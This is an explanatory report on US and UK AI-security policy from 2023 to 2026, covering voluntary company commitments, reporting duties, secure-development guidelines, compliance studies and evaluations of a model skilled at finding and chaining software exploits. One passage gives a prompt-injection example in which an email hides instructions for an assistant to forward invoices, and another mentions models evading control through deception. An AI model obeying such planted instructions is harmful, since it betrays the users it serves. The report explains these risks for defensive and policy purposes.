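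The clause also doesn't specify whose regulations count. Since August 2025 the European Union has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents. A company could argue that these rules cover substantially the same issues and that its promises to the White House have therefore lapsed, even though the United States has no equivalent law. If nobody accepts that argument and Congress never passes one, the promises have no end date.

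The Biden administration presented the promises as a step towards law, calling them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" in its preface. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, called them "a bridge to where we need to go" in KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. The administration said the next steps were an executive order and bipartisan legislation, but would not give a date for the order, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023).

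Axios also warned that the promises fell far short of several bills that members of Congress had just drafted, and that opponents of those bills could cite the promises as a reason to delay. Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, called the promises "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)). The executive order followed three months later. Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models at the end of 2026.

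In the meantime, there was no clear way to enforce the promises, as NPR noted in a report carried by WOUB. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the government would use "every lever" it had, but that "we do need legislation". One possible lever was consumer protection law, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that claimed to have run tests it never ran might face a case, but one that quietly did less testing than people had hoped would be much harder to pursue.

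### Anne Neuberger's part

Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technologies, was the senior cybersecurity official closest to these negotiations. She had spent more than a decade at the NSA and the Pentagon before joining the White House. Her post was separate from the National Cyber Director's. Stanford CISAC's *Anne Neuberger* describes her as primarily responsible for cyber policy and for "components of AI policy", which is consistent with Reed having managed the wider process.

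At the end of April 2023, Neuberger met privately with executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies on the sidelines of the RSA security conference. She urged them to watermark content so that people could recognise AI-generated disinformation, according to FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting*. The White House also gave important AI companies classified briefings on cybersecurity and discussed insider threats with them. The July promises cover both watermarking and insider threats, subjects on which she had been pressing the companies, but it is unclear how much of the text she wrote.

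Neuberger explained her thinking a few days after the extinction statement, in CyberScoop's *Deputy National Security Advisor Anne Neuberger on addressing the security threats*. The interviewer read her the statement and asked whether she agreed, then whether she accepted that AI might threaten the human species. She answered neither question directly, but said that AI presented great risks to society, the economy and national security as well as great promise, and that it had "elements that we don't understand". Asked whether she was a doomer, she said that she generally was not, because such pessimism was hard to combine with a job handling national cyberattacks.

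This remark is about temperament and does not estimate the risk. Someone who deals with emergencies every week needs to believe that the response will help, whatever she thinks about the long run. Neuberger went on to say that AI brought "very new and major risks", and named malicious software, deepfakes, tailored phishing emails and biological weapons. A biological attack could be catastrophic, causing mass casualties. She did not mention losing control of AI.

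Like Lindy Cameron at the NCSC, she wanted to concentrate on present threats and, unlike Easterly, she did not ask anyone to slow down. When asked about Sam Altman's proposal for an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, she replied that officials were still considering which tools suited which threats. "There's a time sequence here," she said, and longer-term efforts should not distract from what the government could do immediately. She described the President and Vice President's May meeting with AI companies as a discussion of "a set of voluntary controls", which she expected to reduce some significant risks and make the companies' work more visible.

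She worked through the companies because they knew the technology best and could put protections in place. She applied this reasoning to watermarking in particular, because an AI company knows whether its own model made an image. The weakness of relying on the companies' knowledge is that outsiders learn mostly what the companies choose to tell them.

Neuberger compared a watermark to the green padlock that a web browser shows for a secure connection. The comparison works for marks on authentic pictures, which she also favoured, because people can learn to distrust a picture without one. It works less well for marks on AI images. If a forger makes a picture of an explosion with a model whose developer made no promise to watermark, the picture will carry no mark, and a viewer who has learned to look for marks may trust it more as a result. In November 2023, when VOA asked her about elections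 for *White House Hopes to Lead Global Charge in 'Promise, Peril'* (2023), she still singled out the watermarking promise, though she said the technology was still evolving.

Neuberger did not think voluntary action was enough in every sector. In early 2024 she told The Record (*NSC's Neuberger on mitigating cyberattacks*) that the government had two models for cybersecurity: CISA gives good advice that companies may ignore, while regulators such as the Transportation Security Administration set rules for pipelines, railways and airlines. She wanted to combine the two by having regulators make sure that companies followed CISA's advice. A ransomware attack in May 2021 had shown the need for enforcement. It shut down the Colonial Pipeline for almost a week and caused fuel shortages on the East Coast. Federal security guidelines for pipelines had been voluntary until then, and the government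 responded with binding directives.

She accepted for AI companies the approach that had failed for pipelines, partly because pipelines had a regulator with legal powers and AI models did not. She was also more willing to consider rules for where AI is used. Under the October 2023 executive order, agencies were assessing the risks of AI in infrastructure, and she gave the example of a system that adjusts the chlorine in drinking water. Officials would use the results to decide whether such uses needed more regulation.

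### The executive order's duty to report

Neuberger also helped write that order, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Rules Can Draw on Approach to Cyber, White House Adviser Says* (2024). President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Most of its sections directed federal agencies to conduct studies or write guidance, but one placed a legal duty on AI developers.

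The order relied on the President's power under the Defense Production Act to demand information from companies. It directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, what it called "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping people make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception.

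Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That was roughly five times what outside researchers thought OpenAI had used for GPT-4, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Anyone who owned a sufficiently large cluster of computers also had to report its location and computing power.

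Developers had to tell the government about three matters:

- their training plans, and how they protected training from interference;
- who held the model's weights, and what physical and digital security protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done about any dangers found.

Two of these overlap with the July promises. A company that had promised to protect its weights now had to describe the protection to officials, who could ask further questions. Wilful refusal to provide information under the Defense Production Act is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company the size of Microsoft, but executives would take the prison term more seriously.

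The duty was still limited. The order set no minimum security standard for weights and no pass mark for the tests, and it did not let officials block a release. A developer that reported alarming results could lawfully release the model the next day, but the government would have known about the danger and could have warned hospitals or asked the developer to wait.

In January 2024 the White House said that Commerce had used the power to obtain information from developers of the most powerful systems. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the only binding federal duty in this period aimed at developers of frontier models, after less than 15 months. The voluntary promises that the duty was meant to build on remained in place.

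### The guidelines for secure AI development

Four weeks after the order, the NCSC and CISA published their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. Cybersecurity agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. The countries included all the Five Eyes members, France, Germany, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore, but not China. Contributors to the drafting included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no company signed the guidelines, so they do not commit developers to anything.

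The guidelines apply the secure by design principle to four stages of an AI system's life. At the design stage, developers should work out how someone might attack the system and limit what it can do. For example, if a company gives an assistant access to its email, an attacker could send a message with hidden instructions to forward every invoice. If the assistant cannot send mail without a person's approval, the attack fails even if the model tries to follow the instructions.

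During development, companies should check where their software and data come from, keep records of both, and know which files an attacker would most want. At deployment, they should protect the model and its weights, prepare for incidents, and release a system only after a proper security evaluation. Once the system is in use, they should watch for odd behaviour, deliver updates safely, and share what they learn about attacks.

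Cameron and Easterly both promoted the document. Cameron said that security had to be a core requirement throughout development, not a postscript. Easterly told Reuters that the document was the first affirmation that AI should be about more than attractive features, low costs and getting to market quickly. She had made the same complaint in the spring, and 17 other countries now supported it.

The agencies set up no way to check whether developers followed the advice, and none of them could punish a developer for rejecting it. Customers could still make parts of the guidelines legally binding on a supplier through a contract. A hospital buying an AI system, for example, can ask the supplier which parts it follows and write the answers into the contract.

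### CISA's Secure by Design pledge

CISA wanted companies to sign more definite commitments. On 8 May 2024, at the RSA Conference, Easterly announced a Secure by Design pledge with 68 signatories, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. By the end of the year, more than 250 companies had signed.

The pledge covers software and online services that companies sell to other organisations. It does not deal with AI specifically, so it touches frontier developers mainly where they also sell ordinary software. It is useful here because it shows how the official who had called for self-regulation designed a voluntary commitment when she had the chance. Signatories agreed to work towards seven goals within a year:

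- getting more customers to use a second proof of identity when they log in;
- reducing default passwords, which the maker sets identically on many copies of a product;
- reducing whole classes of flaw, such as those that let an attacker slip commands into a database;
- getting more customers to install security patches;
- publishing a policy that lets outsiders look for flaws and report them without fear of legal action;
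- recording flaws promptly and accurately in the public catalogue;
- giving customers better evidence when someone has broken into their systems.

These goals are much easier to check than a White House promise to "advance privacy", because a company either has a policy for people who report flaws or doesn't. The deadline also gives journalists and customers a date on which to ask about progress.

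Most of the pledge's goals require only measurable progress, and the company chooses the measurement. If the share of its customers using a second proof of identity rises from 20 to 25 per cent in the year after it signs, the company has made measurable progress, even though three-quarters of its customers still rely on passwords alone. CISA did not audit companies' claims. The pledge encourages a company that made no progress to tell the agency what it tried and what went wrong, but there is no penalty for failure.

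The government could set stricter terms for companies that sold to it. In her last week in office, Neuberger oversaw a second executive order on cybersecurity, which Biden signed on 16 January 2025 (Axios' *Biden cyber legacy defined by AI, China and software security* (2025)). It would have required companies selling software to the federal government to send CISA formal statements, with evidence, that they had developed it securely. A company that refused would have risked losing government contracts. President Trump dropped this requirement in June 2025.

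### The UK code of practice

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025, after a public consultation. The NCSC helped write the code. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said it would make AI systems more resilient to attack and help British innovation thrive.

The code builds on the 2023 guidelines and adds a fifth stage, the end of a system's life. Its 13 principles include training staff about threats to AI, keeping people responsible for what a system does, testing before release, and disposing safely of old models and data. Safe disposal matters because a discarded model may still contain confidential information from its training data. If a bank sells its old servers without erasing a model trained on customers' records, the buyer may be able to extract some of those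 records.

The code is also more precise than the guidelines. It separates what an organisation "shall" do to comply from what it "should" do as good practice. It also assigns each duty to a role, such as the developer of a model, the business that operates a system or the person in charge of the data. It does not cover models that academics build only for research and will not deploy.

The code is voluntary. No company signed it, and the government does not inspect anyone for compliance. Breaking it carries no penalty, although the same conduct may break another law. For example, the data protection regulator could fine a clinic whose badly secured chatbot leaks patients' records.

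The British government next planned to turn the code into an international standard through ETSI, a European standards body. It had done the same with an earlier voluntary code, also with 13 points, which it published in October 2018 for makers of internet-connected consumer products such as cameras and toys. ETSI turned that code into a standard in 2020. Parliament passed a law in 2022, and in April 2024 three of the points became compulsory, including a ban on easily guessed default passwords. Manufacturers that break the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue.

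The ban on weak default passwords began in a voluntary code and took five and a half years to become binding, even though it was technically simple and few people opposed it. On a similar schedule, parts of the AI code would become compulsory in mid-2030.

### Whether companies kept the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive attempt to check whether companies had kept the promises of July 2023. It scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by 31 December 2024, using 30 yes-or-no questions based on the wording of the eight promises. For the promise on model weights, the questions covered whether a company stored the weights securely, ran a programme to detect insider threats and limited access to staff who needed it.

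They then searched each company's blog posts, technical reports, policies and other publications for evidence, but did not use leaks or press reports. A company received a point if these documents showed that it had done what the question described, and nothing otherwise. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

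The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The average for each promise varied widely:

| Promise | Average score in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outside reports of weaknesses | 34% |
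| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |

The paper gives two average scores for model weights, 17 per cent in the abstract and 23 per cent in the table of results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and three out of three in the table. Either average is the lowest of the eight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two out of three, and Amazon and Google each scored one. Ten of the 16 companies scored zero, or 11 if Palantir is included, as it is in the abstract.

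These figures measure what companies disclosed, so they do not show that ten companies left their weights unprotected. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it receives the same zero as one that does not protect them. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish much, and they have a good reason to say little about security, since a detailed description of their defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that on each of the three questions at least one company had disclosed something, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

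The promise also hardly applied to some of the companies that scored zero. Several signatories mostly do not develop their own models and may have had few weights to protect. Meta also scored zero, but it deliberately publishes the weights of its main models. The score is therefore weak evidence about how secure the weights were, though it does show that the public had almost no way to find out.

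The red-teaming results are more worrying for anyone concerned about catastrophe, because companies had promised to publish their testing procedures. Only Anthropic and OpenAI could show tests that covered every danger on the list, from weapons to self-copying. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) examine their models. Some later signatories could reply that their version of the promise let them skip irrelevant dangers. For example, a company that sells marketing software may have had little reason to test it for help with nerve agents.

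High scores can also mislead. Companies that made no audio or images received most of the points for marking such content, which is partly why that average reached 92 per cent. The researchers also credited a helpful step even when the company's other actions worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platform prevents some abuse from being detected. A published policy also does not prove that staff follow it.

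The scoring required a lot of judgement. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 76 per cent, which the researchers call substantial agreement. But two people each answering "yes" at random about half the time would agree on about 50 per cent. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague promises, and "protecting children" is hard to score precisely. Small gaps between companies therefore mean little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large to come from scoring disagreements alone.

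The study also could not establish whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74 per cent, against 39 per cent for the other ten companies. The promises and the forum may have encouraged better conduct, but these companies were already the most involved in safety research, and White House officials had acknowledged in July 2023 that some signatories were already doing part of what they promised. Measuring the effect would have required a record of each company's practices before it signed.

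Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what a company must do, fit its role in the industry and let the public verify the results, for instance through a report six months after signing. CISA's 2024 pledge already had specific goals, a deadline and a defined range of products. But it still left the companies to report on themselves, so a study of the pledge based on their public statements would have much the same limitation.

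## 2025 to March 2026: Easterly turns against self-policing

Jen Easterly left CISA on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office and revoked the October 2023 executive order on AI. While in office, she had asked AI companies to restrain themselves until the government wrote rules. In November 2025, she said the country could no longer rely on them to do so. By then, the government was further from writing them than when she first asked.

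### What became of the federal rules

The revocation ended developers' duty to report to the Commerce Department. On 23 January Trump signed a second order directing agencies to suspend or undo anything they had done under Biden's order that hindered American leadership in AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 preserved CAISI's testing, but only for companies that agreed to it. That left the promises of July 2023. The companies had meant to keep them until regulation took over, but the new administration was mostly removing regulation.

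CISA shrank that same year. In January 2026 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, entered an internal CISA report into a hearing record. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the report showed that at least 998 employees had quit, lost their jobs or moved elsewhere since Trump took office, including 65 who were forcibly reassigned to other agencies. The following month CISA's acting director told a House subcommittee that 2,341 employees remained (Gottumukkala (2026), in *Testimony of Madhu Gottumukkala*). If nobody joined in the meantime, the agency started with about 3,340 people and lost 30 per cent of them, slightly less than the "more than one-third" that journalists usually reported.

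Gottumukkala defended the cuts at the January hearing. He said that CISA had the staff it needed, that results mattered more than head count, and that the agency had dropped work outside its core mission, such as dealing with social media companies over posts about elections. He also put the agency's attrition rate for 2025 at about 7.5 per cent, below the government average. That figure is consistent with the internal report only if it excludes most of the people who took buyouts, lost their jobs or were moved.

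The agency's chief AI officer left in 2025 and CISA did not replace her, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom at CISA to share threat intelligence with. Axios added that some experts had doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts. In March 2026 Nick Andersen, by then the acting director, announced that CISA would hire more than 300 people, according to a letter from Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026) to congressional auditors. The President's budget for the next year, however, proposed cutting as many as 766 posts.

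Easterly thought CISA's loss of staff mattered more than its loss of money. "We were a voluntary agency," she told the Just Security podcast in about June 2025, meaning that companies could refuse to deal with CISA. Companies shared information because they knew and trusted particular officials, and many of the best technical staff had left. An agency that can only ask AI developers to co-operate also needs staff they respect.

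### "Self-policing isn't enough"

On 17 November 2025 Easterly gave an interview on stage at FIA Expo, a conference for the futures industry. "These will be the most powerful weapons of our lifetime," she said of AI. She repeated her comparison with nuclear weapons and said private companies that "answer to investors" were building AI. "Self-policing isn't enough," she concluded, according to FIA. She was speaking as a private citizen, not for CISA or the government.

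Easterly had held much of this view in 2023, when she already distrusted the companies' incentives, wanted binding rules, and described self-regulation as a way to cover the wait for them. By late 2025 she had less confidence in self-regulation as a stopgap. FIA does not report that she accused any company of breaking its word, although Wang and colleagues had by then found that the White House signatories could show, on average, only about half of what they had promised. Her confidence more likely fell because no binding rules were on the way. A stopgap makes sense while a law is coming, but the only federal duty aimed at frontier developers had by then been gone for ten months.

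Her account of the danger had also changed. In 2023 she spoke of an "extinction event" and asked developers to slow down, but FIA's article mentions neither. She warned instead of "mass disruption", a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure in which failures spread from one essential service to another. She told businesses to plan for the worst case because they could not prevent every attack. She was speaking at a conference of traders and exchanges, which might explain the choice of subject, so the omission is weak evidence that she had stopped worrying about extinction.

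She wanted the federal government to adopt one harmonised set of AI rules, based on principles similar to those of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. FIA describes both laws as sorting oversight into tiers of risk, which fits the EU act well. The EU act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, puts strict duties on uses such as running an electricity grid, requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines, and leaves most other uses alone. It treats general-purpose models separately and is strictest with those trained with more than 10^25 operations.

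SB 53, which California's governor had signed seven weeks before she spoke, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Both laws place the heaviest duties on the makers of the most capable models, as Easterly asked Congress to do in 2026.

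By "harmonised" she meant that a company should not have to satisfy several regulators who want the same thing in different forms. Her example was cyber incident reporting, where CISA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had pursued competing rules. Under CISA's rule, once it is final, a bank hit by ransomware would have 72 hours to report to the agency. The SEC gives a listed bank four business days to tell investors after the bank decides the incident is material. Easterly said "the problem isn't regulation; the problem is dumb, sloppy regulation." She called the result of the competing rules "regulatory chaos" and said it led companies to tick boxes instead of reducing risk.

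The Trump administration also objected to a patchwork of state AI laws, but drew a different conclusion. In December 2025 the President ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. No federal requirements for frontier developers were in place to replace them.

### Liability for insecure software

Easterly also called for a law that would make software vendors pay for harm caused by insecure products. She said customers should demand more from vendors instead of "blaming victims for not patching their software". Under the design she had described on the Just Security podcast, vendors who did not follow secure development practices would be liable, while those who did would have a "safe harbor", or legal protection, even if attackers still got in.

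Suppose criminals enter a hospital's network through a scheduling program and the hospital sues the program's maker. The maker would probably lose if it had shipped every copy with the same default password. A safe harbour would protect it if it had followed an accepted standard and the criminals had used a flaw that nobody could reasonably have found. Someone therefore has to write the standard, and in practice the safe harbour works much like regulation that injured customers enforce.

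On the podcast she praised the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for most products with digital parts and takes full effect in December 2027. She expected it to influence products elsewhere, as European privacy law had done, because companies that sell in Europe must meet its terms anyway.

This kind of liability would only partly reach AI developers. If an attacker uses a chatbot to find a flaw in the scheduling program, Easterly's proposal would hold the program's maker liable for the flaw, but not obviously the chatbot's developer for helping to find it. She relied on the federal rules to restrain developers, and she thought competition would keep them from restraining themselves.

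### Why two companies might race when both would rather slow down

A simple example can test her argument about investors. Developers A and B have each trained a model that might help people attack infrastructure. Each can slow down by testing for six more months, or race by releasing the model now. The illustrative numbers below show what each outcome is worth to the company's investors, after subtracting the company's own losses from any accident.

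| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B slows down, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so each races and gets 3, though both would prefer the 6 they could each get by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A's directors may be sincere when they tell the public they would like everyone to slow down.

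Racing gains a company 2 whatever its rival does, and a voluntary promise carries no fine to offset that gain. A large enough fine, such as a guaranteed 3, makes slowing down the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that race, the fine has to exceed 4 to have the same effect.

Verification without a fine does nothing if the companies choose only once, because A gains from racing even when it knows that B has slowed down. Verification helps when the choice repeats and each company can respond to the other. Suppose the payoffs recur every quarter and A and B agree, with no end date, that each will slow down as long as the other does. If A cheats and B finds out after one quarter, A gets 8 and then 3, a total of 11 after two quarters, against 12 for keeping the agreement. If B takes a year to find out, A has 32 by then, against 24 for keeping the agreement. It would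 take three more quarters for A to end up worse off, and AI moves so fast that A might hope to have won by then.

The example also depends on what the companies believe. A developer that thought a hasty release might kill everyone, including its own investors, would value racing alone at less than 8. If the value falls to 5, A prefers to slow down when B does and races only out of fear that B will race. Reliable verification is then enough, without a fine. If the signers of the extinction statement meant it literally, they should have been in this situation, which explains why Easterly could reasonably ask them in 2023 to come together. If a third developer outside the agreement cuts the value of a joint slowdown from 6 to 2, A and B are better off racing and have no reason to agree to slow down.

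### Reputation, customers and the courts

Companies have reasons for caution that Easterly did not mention in her remark about investors. Banks and hospitals are among the customers AI developers most want, and they avoid suppliers with a record of accidents. If a developer loses business because of a reckless release, the loss has the same effect as a fine of that amount, and investors will favour restraint.

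Companies do not always give in to the pressure to race. In June 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had limited access to models that were unusually good at finding software flaws, Easterly (2026) wrote in the New York Times article *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I.* that both companies had shown "a kind of self-restraint rare in an industry" where competition favours quick and broad release. She still wanted Congress to require testing, secure development and deployment controls for the most advanced models, because under a voluntary scheme nobody can guarantee that government experts will see a dangerous model before its release, when the company has the strongest incentive to hurry.

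Concern for reputation restrains a company only where customers can see what it does and care about it. Outsiders could find almost nothing about how most of the companies that signed the White House commitments protected their model weights, so a careless company would have lost few customers over it. The people harmed may also not be customers. If an attacker used a chatbot to shut off a town's water, residents who had never used the chatbot could not respond by taking their business elsewhere.

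Courts could make developers pay for harm to such people, but liability deters less as the harm grows. Suppose racing adds a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that costs others 500, in the units of the table. A developer that had to pay in full would slow down, because its expected cost of 5 would exceed the 2 it gains by racing. But a company worth 100 can pay at most 100 before it goes bankrupt, so its expected cost is only 1 and it still gains by racing. Liability is thus a better answer to ordinary data breaches than to mass casualties, which supports Easterly's preference for checks before release where a model could do catastrophic harm.

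### The March 2026 cyber strategy

On 6 March 2026, the White House set out a different approach in *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*. It promised to remove "burdensome, ineffective regulations" and work closely with industry, and it announced no new duties for companies, though the word "voluntary" does not appear in the strategy. It also promised to protect American AI models and data centres and to use AI agents to defend networks, but it did not mention testing models for dangerous capabilities.

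The White House also said it would "address liability", without explaining how. Easterly could have read this as support for making vendors responsible, but it could equally mean protecting companies from lawsuits, since the phrase appears in a sentence about reducing the burden of compliance.

Analysts disagreed about how new the strategy was. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrored earlier government policy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) called the pillar on regulation one of the clearest departures from President Biden's 2023 strategy, and it has the better case on this point. Biden had called for new cybersecurity and privacy laws. He had also proposed that cloud companies check who rents their computers, to stop attackers from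 renting them anonymously, and the new strategy dropped that proposal.

Three days later, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a telecommunications forum that the government did not want to push "a compliance checklist onto industry" as a way to shift the blame after an attack, according to The Record's *New White House cyber strategy pledges to ease regulations*. He said the SEC's disclosure rule and CISA's unfinished reporting rule needed attention. Easterly had complained about the same two rules. Both thought overlapping rules waste effort, but they differed over what should remain once the overlap was removed. Cairncross hinted at baseline security standards for AI companies, similar to the secure by design campaign under Biden, but did not say what the standards would contain.

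Thompson called the strategy "impressively underachieving" and complained that it gave no plan for reaching its goals. It was four pages long, compared with 35 for Biden's. A short strategy can work if detailed plans follow. Cairncross had said in November that a list of actions would accompany this one, but none was published with it.

### Bad software as the root problem

Easterly was optimistic about cybersecurity during these months. At FIA Expo she repeated one of her favourite lines, that the country has "a software quality problem", not a cybersecurity one. The abstract of her talk the next day, the University of Oxford's *The End of Cybersecurity* (2025), traced the problem to 1988, when flawed software led to the first internet crash. A program called the Morris worm spread partly by sending other programs messages that were too long for the space set aside for them. The excess overwrote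 neighbouring memory and gave the worm control. Programmers were still making this kind of mistake almost 40 years later.

Easterly gave the economic reasons in *The End of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs. Much of the code that runs critical infrastructure is decades old, and rewriting it securely had cost too much to make business sense. She wrote that the United States also had no enforceable baseline for software security and no penalty for falling below one, which made unsafe design "a rational business choice" for vendors.

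AI removes the obstacle of cost. A model can read an old program and rewrite it in a language that prevents memory errors, and engineers can then run both versions on the same inputs to check that they behave alike. But the vendor still needs a reason to do the rewrite, and liability can provide one. Suppose a rewrite costs $20 million by hand, and the old program's flaws will cost customers $5 million on average. A vendor liable for those losses would still leave the program alone, because paying for them is cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of the rewrite to $2 million, a liable vendor will do it, while one that is not liable still saves $2 million by doing nothing. On these figures, customers get better software only if AI lowers the cost and the vendor is liable.

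Easterly told an audience in San Diego that autumn that AI "will lead to the end of cybersecurity", provided people built, deployed and governed it securely (SC Media's *Expert says AI could make cybersecurity teams obsolete*). She was more careful in March 2026 at the RSA Conference, whose organiser, RSAC, had made her its chief executive in January. The administration then cancelled its officials' appearances there, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In The Register's *Jen Easterly, cybersecurity's 'relentless optimist'* (2026), she said that the security industry, worth nearly $250 billion, would survive, but she expected AI to end the "soulless cycle" of patching and make ransomware "a shocking anomaly". She acknowledged that attackers were using AI to tailor phishing emails to each victim, but said she had not seen it create any new kind of cyber risk.

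Other speakers at the conference were gloomier. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, Morgan Adamski, a former senior official at US Cyber Command, and Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic's experience two months later supported this. The company and about 50 partners had by then found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. Easterly accepted that cleaning up old code faster would not be enough. She argued in her analysis of the project, quoted in Paranj's *The Aftermarket She Diagnosed is the Aftermarket She Prescribed*, that developers must use AI to "move security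 to the point of creation", so that new programs start with fewer flaws.

Mick Leach, a security officer at the vendor Abnormal AI, objected in Enterprise Security Tech that people are the biggest problem and better code would not solve it. A criminal can call a company's help desk, imitate an employee's voice and ask for a new password without exploiting any software flaw. AI makes such calls easier, so ransomware could remain common even if software improved greatly. Vendors can limit the damage, for example by requiring a physical security key to log in, but Easterly's argument about code isn't enough to support her claim that ransomware could become rare.

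Her optimism is compatible with her warning about weapons because the two mostly concern different periods and different harms. She expects defenders to gain in the long run, once software flaws have been fixed. Until then, attackers can use AI to find the same flaws that vendors can, and in Foreign Affairs she warned that time to fix them was running out as adversaries adopted AI. Secure software would not protect a country from the biological and chemical attacks she described in 2023, because a terrorist could still learn from a model how to grow a virus.

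## April to August 2026: Claude Mythos, the US testing order and the Five Eyes warning

In March 2026 Easterly said she had not seen AI create any new kind of cyber risk. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not offer it to the public. Hackers have always searched programs for mistakes, so the risk was still an old one, but a model could now do most of the searching. Officials who had spent three years discussing what AI might do could now discuss a specific model's test results. By the end of August the US government had ordered a testing scheme for such models and forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them, and the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies had warned business leaders to prepare.

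### What Mythos Preview found

In July 2023 Sami Khoury, then head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, thought AI was still some way from writing good exploits. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) called Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits a "step-change" over earlier models. They were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into working exploits and then join these into a complete attack.

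Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

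These three examples are strong evidence because the software's maintainers patched the flaws. Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of flaws rested more on its own word. The company could not describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would later let it prove what it had known in April.

### What the UK AI Security Institute measured

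The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, examined Mythos Preview independently. It first used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must break into a small test system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

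A real attack requires many such successes in a row, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker needs 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

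Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes the kind of equipment used to run industrial plants. It got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could have attacked the industrial part. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

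Ten attempts is a small sample, so luck could explain much of the rise from three successes to six. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six times or more in about another quarter. The results are better evidence that both versions could sometimes do the whole job than that the newer one was twice as good.

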